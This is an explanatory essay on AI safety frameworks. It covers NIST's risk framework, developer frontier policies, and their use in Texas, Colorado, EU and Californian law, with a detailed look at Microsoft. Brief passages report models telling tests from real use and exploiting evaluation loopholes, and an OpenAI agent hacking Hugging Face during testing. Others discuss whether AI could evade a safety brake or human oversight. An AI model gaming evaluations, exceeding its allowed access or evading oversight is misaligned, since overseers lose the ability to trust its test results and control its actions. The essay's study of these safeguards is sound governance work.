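# Safety frameworks for AI developers: what it means to build regulation on them, and whether they constrain decisions

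## What an AI safety framework is

An AI safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer identifies, measures and reduces the risks of its AI systems. Governments and standards bodies write some as general guides for any organisation. AI companies write others about their own models, and publish them to tell outsiders what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to these frameworks.

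There are two kinds of AI safety frameworks. A process framework, usually written by a government or standards body, lists the steps of risk management but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A frontier safety framework is written by a developer for its most capable ("frontier") models. It matches particular dangerous capabilities with safeguards (measures that lower the risk, such as refusing dangerous requests or limiting access).

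### Process frameworks: the NIST example

The main process framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. A 2020 act of Congress directed NIST to produce it, and NIST released it in January 2023 after workshops and public comment on two drafts. The framework is voluntary and applies to every sector, so it covers a bank's credit model as much as a chatbot. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be.

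The working part, the "Core", has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST breaks these down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them worded as outcomes for the organisation to reach. For example, a hospital might want a model to sort emergency patients by urgency. Under *govern*, the hospital would settle who is responsible for what. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes the outcome that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so a senior executive would answer for the choice to use the model. Under *map*, the hospital would work out what the system is for and whom it could hurt, and write down its risk tolerance, which might be how many urgent patients the model may wrongly send to the back of the queue.

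Under *measure*, staff test the system against what they mapped. They should show, among other things, that the remaining risk stays within the tolerance and that the system can fail safely, for example by passing a doubtful case to a nurse. Under *manage*, the hospital acts on the results and has to decide whether to go ahead with the system at all. NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". It expects most users to set up governance first and then map, but organisations may work in any order and choose among the subcategories.

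The hospital in this example sets its own limit on misplaced patients. The NIST framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Under the framework, an organisation should follow any limit already set by law or by its sector's guidelines, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance itself. Two hospitals could therefore follow the framework through all 72 subcategories, with the same model and the same test results, and one could deploy the model while the other refused, because they had set different limits. NIST leaves this choice open because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application, and it also concedes that experts do not yet agree on how to measure AI risk. Since organisations can set different limits, their use of the framework is evidence about their procedures, but only weak evidence about how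 safe their products are.

NIST has since added a companion document for generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for critical infrastructure (April 2026). NIST says on its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that it is revising version 1.0.

### The parts of a frontier safety framework

A company that writes about its own models can be more specific than NIST, and most try to be. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve published frameworks and found nine recurring elements. The counts below, from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), record only whether an element is present, so a firm promise counts the same as a loose one.

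| Element | What the developer describes | Frameworks that have it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model in use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will not release a model | 9 |
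| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building it | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the company revises the document | 12 |

A safety framework usually begins with the dangers it covers. Developers work from threat models, which are plausible pathways from a model to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend), while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, overlaps only a little with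 Google DeepMind's. It names malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

For each danger, the developer then describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which further safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, as METR quotes it, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons of mass destruction. A higher threshold covers models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Most thresholds concern "uplift", how much more a person could do with the model than without it, so they need a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because each new model might add little to the one before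 it even when the total increase is large. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words and argues that this allows flexibility while the science is young. xAI and Magic, a small developer of coding models, rely more on benchmark scores.

Tests show whether a model has reached a threshold. For biology, they include expert-written questions and uplift trials, in which researchers compare what novices achieve with and without the model. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, a public biology benchmark, and a test of whether the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen. A test that doesn't draw out a model's full capabilities makes the model look safer than it is. This is why METR lists full elicitation as a separate element, though fewer frameworks contain it than any other. The problem seems to be growing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare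 and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Safeguards come in two main kinds. Developers protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. They also restrict what users can get from the model by limiting access or training it to refuse certain requests.

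A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop development or release of a model until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic changed this part of the policy in 2026. By METR's count, six of the twelve frameworks have conditions for halting both development and release: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI have them for release only, Magic and Nvidia for development only, and Cohere for neither. A promise to halt only release does not cover harm that a model causes while it is still inside the company. Such harm is a practical concern, since OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that an AI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform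 for sharing AI models, during testing.

The company itself normally judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, adds that this group may review the company's determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Some developers are less clear about who decides. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, lists unclear decision authority among the weaknesses of current frameworks.

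The last part covers revision, and companies revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from September 2023 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" from the start. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came near the top threshold for cyberattacks. There are good reasons to update rules about a technology that changes this quickly, but the power to revise also lets a developer move a threshold just as a model approaches it.

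### One rule, from test result to release

The core of a frontier safety framework is a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a certain ability, the company puts certain safeguards in place before developing or deploying the model further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has such rules for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each area, High and Critical.

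Under the biological rule, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a "novice" meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It has tested whether versions of its models without safeguards can help novices create such threats, and found that models like deep research, its tool for long research tasks, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully doing so. A model on the cusp is still below High, so the rule does not yet delay its release.

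Suppose the next model does better on the same tests, and OpenAI concludes that it has reached the High threshold. OpenAI must then apply appropriate security controls while development continues, and it cannot release the model until it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Engineers might train the model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, add filters that catch what the training misses, and have testers try to get around both. At the Critical threshold, where a model could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must have safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model.

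Developers faced this choice in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. OpenAI has also held a model back. Its November post gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

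The rule contains no numbers, so OpenAI decides what counts as "meaningful" help and when a risk is "sufficiently" small. This makes the two families more similar than they first appear. NIST lets each organisation set its own acceptable level of risk, and OpenAI sets its level in words that it also interprets.

### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December.

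Only a few companies had safety frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies were to give details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments had no legal force, and each company chose its own thresholds.

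Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, about ten months after the French summit, twelve of them had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are harder to classify, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's count seems to be the latest, but the number may be higher by now because California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework whether or not they joined the Seoul commitments.

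### Laws, standards, system cards and model specifications

Unlike a law, a framework on its own binds a company only if the company agrees to it, and the company can rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) still described its policy in February as a "voluntary framework". However, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) has responded with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match the Californian and European rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

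A technical standard is a specification that a standards body has agreed on, usually precise enough for an assessor to check a product or process against it. NIST's framework is too open-ended for that. NIST works on standards in a separate "zero drafts" project, which produces early texts meant to speed up standardisation. In July 2026 it released a zero draft with guidance and templates for publicly documenting AI systems.

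A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The framework contains the rules the company adopted in advance, and the card records what happened when the company applied them to one model, so an outsider needs both to check the company's conduct. California's law requires large developers to report the results of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that developers who already disclose these results in system cards satisfy the requirement.

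Safety frameworks are most easily confused with documents about how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" describe the values a model should show in its answers and actions, such as honesty and avoiding harm. News reports, such as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, sometimes call these documents frameworks too. A safety framework is about the company's conduct. A developer could break its own framework by releasing a well-behaved model before completing the required tests.

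## What it can mean to build on a framework

Building on the NIST framework may mean only that a company has told its staff to use it, or it may mean that a lawmaker wants to fine companies that ignore it. To tell such uses apart, it helps to know who writes the content, who checks whether a company follows it, and what happens if the company does not.

### Uses that need no statute

A company adopts a framework internally when it makes the framework's steps part of its own procedures. The hospital in the earlier example did this with NIST's framework, and its own staff checked the results. If they had skipped a step, people outside the hospital might not have known.

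A company attests when it tells customers that it follows a framework, for instance in a contract or a sales document. Customers can rely on the statement, and a false one can lead to a claim for breach of contract or deception. The value of the statement depends on how precise the framework is. An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but two companies could truthfully claim to follow NIST's looser framework after doing quite different things.

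A government buyer can make a framework a condition of sale. US defence buyers do this with a different NIST document, Special Publication 800-171, which sets cybersecurity requirements that suppliers must meet if they handle certain sensitive but unclassified information. Depending on the contract, either the supplier or an outside assessor checks compliance, and a supplier that falls short can lose the work. Compliance can be checked because the requirements are specific. For example, one is multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. A buyer that put NIST's AI framework into a contract would have to add details, such as which tests the supplier must run and what result is good enough. Otherwise almost any supplier with a documented process could qualify.

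A standards body or agency extends a framework when it writes guidance for a kind of system that the original did not cover in detail. NIST did this in 2024 with its Generative AI Profile. A company can ignore an extension without penalty, but the extension can acquire legal force later if a legislature refers to it, as happened with the Profile in Texas.

### Uses that need a statute

A statute can protect a company from liability if it followed a framework, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. It can also require companies to follow the framework and penalise those that don't. European Union law has a related device called the presumption of conformity. If a product meets an approved standard, the authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

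| Use | Who writes the content | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal adoption | The framework's author, with details from the company | The company | Nothing outside the company |
| Attestation to customers | The framework's author, with details from the company | The customer, or an auditor the company hires | Lost business, or a legal claim over a false statement |
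| Procurement condition | The framework's author and the government buyer | The buyer, an assessor or the supplier itself | The supplier can lose the contract |
| Extension | The body that writes the new guidance | Nobody | Nothing |
| Safe harbour | The framework's author, once the legislature has picked the framework | An enforcer or court, after an alleged violation | The company loses a defence |
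| Presumption of conformity | A standards body, at the authorities' request | The authorities | The company must show in some other way that it meets the law |
| Legal duty | The legislature, which may borrow from a framework | An enforcer or court | A penalty |

A company that fails to meet the conditions of a safe harbour does not break the law just by failing. It only loses one defence if it is accused of breaking some other rule. The strength of a safe harbour therefore depends on the rules it provides a defence against, and in Texas these are narrow.

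### Texas: a defence for violations that a company discovers

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA), effective from 1 January 2026, mostly prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with harmful intent, such as the intent to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group (Texas Legislature, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, apart from some follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies, and the company first gets 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over an undeployed system.

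The NIST document forms part of a defence. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through outside feedback, through testing, or by following state agencies' guidelines. It is also not liable for a violation that it discovers through an internal review, but only if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI.

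Suppose a letting agency's internal review finds that an employee set up its screening model to reject tenants of one religion. If the agency substantially complied with the NIST Profile, it has a defence. Without a framework, it would have to rely on the 60-day cure period or show that it found the problem another way. If the agency had found the problem by testing the model, it would not have needed a framework for the defence.

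Lawyers disagree about how far this defence goes. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a separate defence from discovering the violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance as a condition that applies when a company finds a violation in its own risk review. The wording favours this narrower reading, since the clause begins with a defendant who "discovers a violation" and the framework only qualifies one method of discovery. On that reading, a company cannot escape liability just by showing that it complied with the framework.

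### Colorado: a duty and a defence that never took effect

Colorado went further than Texas on paper. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, used NIST's framework in both a duty and a defence. The Act addressed algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan.

Deployers, the companies that use such systems, had to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable" in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. What was reasonable also depended on the company's size, the kind of system and the sensitivity of its data. A small lender could have done less than a national bank, and neither had to complete every NIST subcategory. The attorney general could require a deployer to hand over its risk management policy within 90 days.

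The defence was stricter than the one in Texas. A company had to both discover and cure the violation, whereas the Texas clause on discovery does not require a cure. It also had to comply with a framework however it found the violation, including through testing. If it relied on NIST, it had to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 as well, although either was enough as a benchmark for the duty. The company had to prove all of this and could use the defence only against the attorney general.

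It is unclear how a company would have proved that it was "in compliance with" the NIST framework, which has no mandatory steps. The Act gave the attorney general power to make rules about the defence, and these might have settled the question. But Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start on 30 June. The 2024 version will therefore not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

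The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST or any risk management framework. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The law does not require them to run a risk management programme, and complying with it is no defence under any other law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

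Of the two states, only Texas still gives NIST's work legal effect. Both legislatures referred to the latest version of the NIST document they chose. This keeps a statute up to date, but it also lets a federal agency change, without a vote in Texas, what a Texas company must do to qualify for the defence.

### The European Union: standards behind legal requirements

The EU checks a standard before giving it legal effect. According to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, EU product legislation since 1985 has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request. The EU's AI Act uses the same method.

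According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems in ten areas, from data quality to human oversight. National standards bodies send the experts. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the text. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the AI Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. From then on, a system that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the Act, and the authorities have to prove otherwise.

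Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A company that follows a standard on quality management therefore gets no presumption that its system is accurate. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" in certain conditions, and these carry the same presumption.

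Progress has been uneven. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced EN 18286, a quality management standard. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN-CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it becomes applicable under a Commission decision on 14 October. A separate standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft in May.

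The Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute for EN 18286, because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the EU Act requires. Colorado's 2024 Act would have let companies use the same standard as part of a defence. These positions don't contradict each other, because the two laws had different aims, but they show that a respected standard may be a poor match for a particular law. The EU procedure includes a step at which someone has to check whether the standard matches the law.

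### Two hard cases

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model that, according to the developer's own tests, would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

Alder works through all 72 of NIST's subcategories, then its executives write down a high risk tolerance and release the model. Birch has no NIST paperwork, but its own safety framework has a capability threshold that rules out releasing a model that gives novices this kind of help, so it holds the model back.

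One could fairly object that Alder did not really follow the NIST framework, which advises organisations to stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. I expect many risk managers would agree.

But Alder itself decides whether the risk is catastrophic and whether the company has managed it, and the framework gives no outsider the power to overrule those decisions.

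By its own account, Alder has therefore adopted the NIST framework internally, and it can tell customers so. It would also satisfy a government buyer that required only the process. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, Alder's files would have helped show that it had a reasonable programme if they dealt with discrimination, but the pathogen would have been irrelevant. In Texas, Alder probably doesn't need the safe harbour, because it did not release the model with the aim of encouraging crime. In the EU, Alder gets no presumption of conformity, because NIST's framework is not a harmonised standard.

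Birch has adopted its own frontier safety framework, and can attest to that, but it has not built on NIST's in any of these senses. It would lose a contract that required NIST's process. In Texas, its framework is unlikely to count as "nationally or internationally recognized", so it probably could not use the defence for violations it finds through internal review, though it could still use the one for violations it finds through testing. Under Colorado's 2024 Act it would probably have had no defence at all. In the EU, it would need other evidence that it complied with the law. Neither company has extended a framework, because neither has written guidance for others.

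Birch is in the weaker legal position under most of these rules, even though it kept the dangerous model off the market. NIST's process is still useful, though. Birch's threshold covers only one danger, so Birch could keep to it and still sell a hiring tool that turns away disabled applicants. A company that maps everyone its system might hurt is more likely to notice such a problem. Colorado's legislators were worried about discrimination across thousands of ordinary businesses, and a broad process suited that concern better than a list of thresholds would have.

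A legislator who copies a process into law can expect records, tests and a named person who answers for the decision, but the process doesn't determine what the decision will be. To limit the risk, the statute also has to specify what level of risk or capability is too high, who judges whether a model has reached it, and what happens to a company that releases the model anyway. The legislature can leave the level to a standards body, but it then needs to make sure that the standard sets one. EN 18286 would not be enough, because it sets requirements for a company's quality management system, according to its abstract on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The legislature can also leave the level to the developer's own framework, as California does, but the limit is then only as strict as the developer makes it.

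## How Microsoft has built on frameworks and asked governments to do the same

Microsoft trains its own AI models, distributes OpenAI's, and sells products that run on both, so almost any AI law would affect it. Since 2023 it has adopted NIST's framework, written its own frontier safety framework, and asked governments to base rules on documents like these. It has also asked for laws that go much further than any framework.

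### The 2023 blueprint

Microsoft set out its position in May 2023, four months after NIST released its framework, in *Governing AI*, a policy paper with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith. The first of the paper's five proposals is to "implement and build upon new government-led AI safety frameworks". Microsoft's main reason was speed, since NIST had already developed a framework with help from Microsoft and others, and governments could use it at once instead of starting again.

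Three of Microsoft's four suggestions under this proposal were promises about its own conduct. It would implement the NIST framework over the summer of 2023. Before releasing a high-risk system, it would have experts from outside the product team attack it to find weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. It would also work with other companies and governments on standards for the most capable models.

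Microsoft also proposed a US executive order under which federal agencies would buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from suppliers that had attested to implementing NIST's framework. Critical decision systems are those that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Suppliers would make this statement themselves, as they already did for cybersecurity.

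Microsoft seems to have recognized that a contract could not rely on NIST's framework alone. Under its plan, suppliers would attest that they met a "minimum bar", which a new NIST program office could set. Microsoft also suggested standard contract language with a baseline of actions, training for procurement staff, and NIST profiles for public-sector uses. But the plan did not specify what the minimum bar should contain or propose that anyone outside the supplier check the attestation. Alder, the hypothetical developer that completed NIST's whole process and then released a dangerous model, could have truthfully attested to meeting the bar unless the program office had also set limits on risk.

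Two of Microsoft's other requests needed new laws. One concerned AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Microsoft wanted the government to define a class of high-risk systems and require a "safety brake" in each, which would disengage the system if it behaved in unintended ways. The government would make sure operators tested these systems regularly. Operators could run them only in licensed data centres, where people would have a second chance to intervene.

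Microsoft itself raised the objection that a capable enough AI system might work around the brake. It replied that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Claude and concluded that they could not evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. Microsoft accepted that such research had to continue. Its reply was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it is much weaker after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face during testing in 2026.

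Microsoft also asked governments to require a licence to develop or deploy the most powerful models, and to create a new regulator to run the scheme. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for licensing a week earlier. Microsoft suggested that developers should notify the regulator before large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, and have both internal and outside experts test a model before release. At first, the amount of computing power used in training would determine which models needed a licence. A measure of capability would replace it later, since better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power. Data centres that test or deploy these models would need licences too.

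Microsoft argued that society "shouldn't leave these issues of societal importance to good judgment and self-restraint alone", because some developers would use AI as a weapon and others would underestimate the difficulty of making it safe. NIST's framework could not solve this problem, partly because it was voluntary. Another reason was that it dealt with how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, as The Seattle Times' *Microsoft calls for a new U.S. agency and licensing for AI* noted at the time.

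The company repeated its support in September. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) endorsed the "Blumenthal-Hawley framework", which included licensing by an independent oversight body. This framework is an outline for legislation by two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, rather than a safety framework.

### Microsoft's promises about itself

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Microsoft (2023) published its own list of fourteen commitments, in which it repeated the requests for licensing and procurement rules. Microsoft promised to implement NIST's framework across the company and to attest to its alignment with the framework in customer contracts. It also promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model and to have outside experts test the model before release.

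The promise about outside experts is easier to check than the one about NIST's framework, because it depends only on whether the experts tested the model before its release. NIST's framework is so loose that a customer who thought Microsoft had tested a product badly would struggle to prove the attestation false. The NIST promise may also have required little new work, since Microsoft described its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, as already "closely aligned" with the framework.

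Later that year the UK government asked AI companies to describe their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. In its reply, Microsoft (2023) explained its practices in the terms of NIST's four functions, and used its chatbot Bing Chat as an example:

- **Map:** red teams attacked the underlying model with OpenAI's help, and then attacked the finished application. Other testers looked for problems that ordinary users might meet.
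- **Measure:** staff developed metrics for harmful content, for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and for answers without support in a source. They ran these measurements again whenever the product changed.
- **Manage:** Microsoft released the product in stages, filtered its output, added links to sources, and limited the length of conversations, because long ones tended to drift.

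Under *govern*, Microsoft described a Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by Smith and the company's chief technology officer, and a Deployment Safety Board that it shares with OpenAI. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review by this board before a model's first release, and the board reviewed GPT-4. Microsoft then reviews each product separately.

Several of these practices are older than NIST's framework, which was published in 2023. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 and the joint board's processes in 2021. So the reply to the UK government is evidence that NIST's terms suited what Microsoft was doing, but we can't tell from it whether Microsoft did anything differently because of NIST.

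### The Frontier Governance Framework, step by step

Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and published the first version of its frontier safety framework in February 2025. The current version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from February 2026. It tracks five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

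When Microsoft trains a large new language model, it first screens it with benchmarks of general ability, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft treats these benchmarks as indirect, early warnings of danger, on the theory that a model good enough to help with a weapon will also be good at science. It intends to use more direct tests as those tests improve. It picks benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, so that there is room to see progress. Microsoft screens the model during the main phase of training ("pre-training"), after that phase, after the later refinement known as post-training, before release, and at least every six months from then on. The screening might miss a model with unremarkable general abilities but unusual skill in biology.

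If the model shows "frontier capabilities", Microsoft assesses it more deeply. Testers look directly for the tracked capabilities and try to bring out the model's full ability by training it further on the task, giving it tools, or combining several copies. They are supposed to allow for the resources a real attacker would have. Microsoft also uses outside evaluators, but internal experts who are independent of the development team decide how to involve them.

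The assessors may consider how much the model adds to tools that are already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This baseline changes over time, unlike OpenAI's, which is fixed at the tools of 2021. If other developers release more capable open-weight models, the same Microsoft model adds less and could receive a lower rating.

The result is a rating for each capability, at one of four levels:

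| Level | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives only public information, or does not answer | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks, such as software tasks of under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Helps a low-skilled person with simple attacks such as phishing | Does software tasks of a few hours, but needs people to correct complex errors |
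| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with a science education with a known one | Gives meaningful help to a person of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks | Does varied tasks worth several days of human work, or most coding at expert level |
| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets a well-resourced expert defeat hardened targets in new ways | Automates all of AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

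Microsoft has no levels yet for loss of control or harmful manipulation. It says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. For now, it has promised to track these two dangers but hasn't specified what result would require more safeguards.

If the new model gives a biology graduate meaningful help with a known pathogen, it is rated High, and Microsoft must protect the weights against most criminal hackers and against insiders, using encryption, restricted access and simulated theft attempts. The framework requires the strongest security for Critical models, but Microsoft concedes that the necessary practices still need work. The level of security depends on the model's rating before safeguards are applied, because a thief could get around the safeguards.

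Microsoft also trains the model to refuse such requests, monitors for abuse, and may give the model to a small group of trusted users first. It then tests the model again with these safeguards in place, and the rating must be Low or Medium before release.

Staff then send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Staff must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The officers make the final decision and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

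Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if, while applying its framework, it finds any risk, including loss of control, that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". The pause would last until safeguards can address the risk. But, as at OpenAI, the company itself decides what is sufficient.

The framework governs Microsoft's own frontier models and third-party models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned. OpenAI models that Microsoft sells without such changes therefore appear to fall outside it. The joint board still matters for those models. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026), Smith said that both companies staff the board and that it helps determine when models are safe to release.

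### What changed after a year of new laws

Microsoft revised the framework after New York and California passed frontier safety laws and the EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The revised text is stricter than Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) in some places and looser in others.

Microsoft has added loss of control, harmful manipulation and screening after post-training to its framework. It now promises to publish every material revision within 30 days, whereas before it published updates when it adopted them, "where appropriate". It has also added more detail on incidents, including reports to regulators.

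But Microsoft used to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now does so only if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example because customers become able to fine-tune it. Microsoft also used to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. The older version defined "frontier capabilities" as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one general ability, or performance beyond them in most. The new version uses the term without this definition.

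Microsoft has also changed its rule for which models to screen. In 2025 it screened any model that it expected to have frontier capabilities, and any model whose pre-training used more than 10^26 computing operations. In 2026 it screens models covered by frontier laws, such as those of the EU, California and New York, and models that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. This makes compliance simpler, but Microsoft could screen fewer models if legislators narrowed those laws.

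Microsoft attributes the new review schedule to "regulatory obligations" and the new timing of deeper assessments to emerging industry standards. The review schedule is a warning to legislators that a company that had promised more than the law required may cut its promise back to the legal minimum. Still, Microsoft kept the same levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and the same pause commitment.

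Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the revision as an increase in transparency, with no shift in "operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with the longer intervals, unless staff were already working to the new schedule.

### The internal standard and outside testers

Few of Microsoft's products involve its own frontier models. Most of its AI goes through the Responsible AI Standard, which the company rewrote over the past year. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and staff analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The new standard has separate chapters for AI that Microsoft develops and for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as agents or frontier models. The frontier requirements give product teams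 the same obligations as the Frontier Governance Framework.

Microsoft still organises this work under NIST's four functions, and adds a central review before release. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and a system directs them to the relevant requirements. Products that could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, safety or human rights also need a "sensitive use" review. The hospital's model for sorting emergency patients would probably need one.

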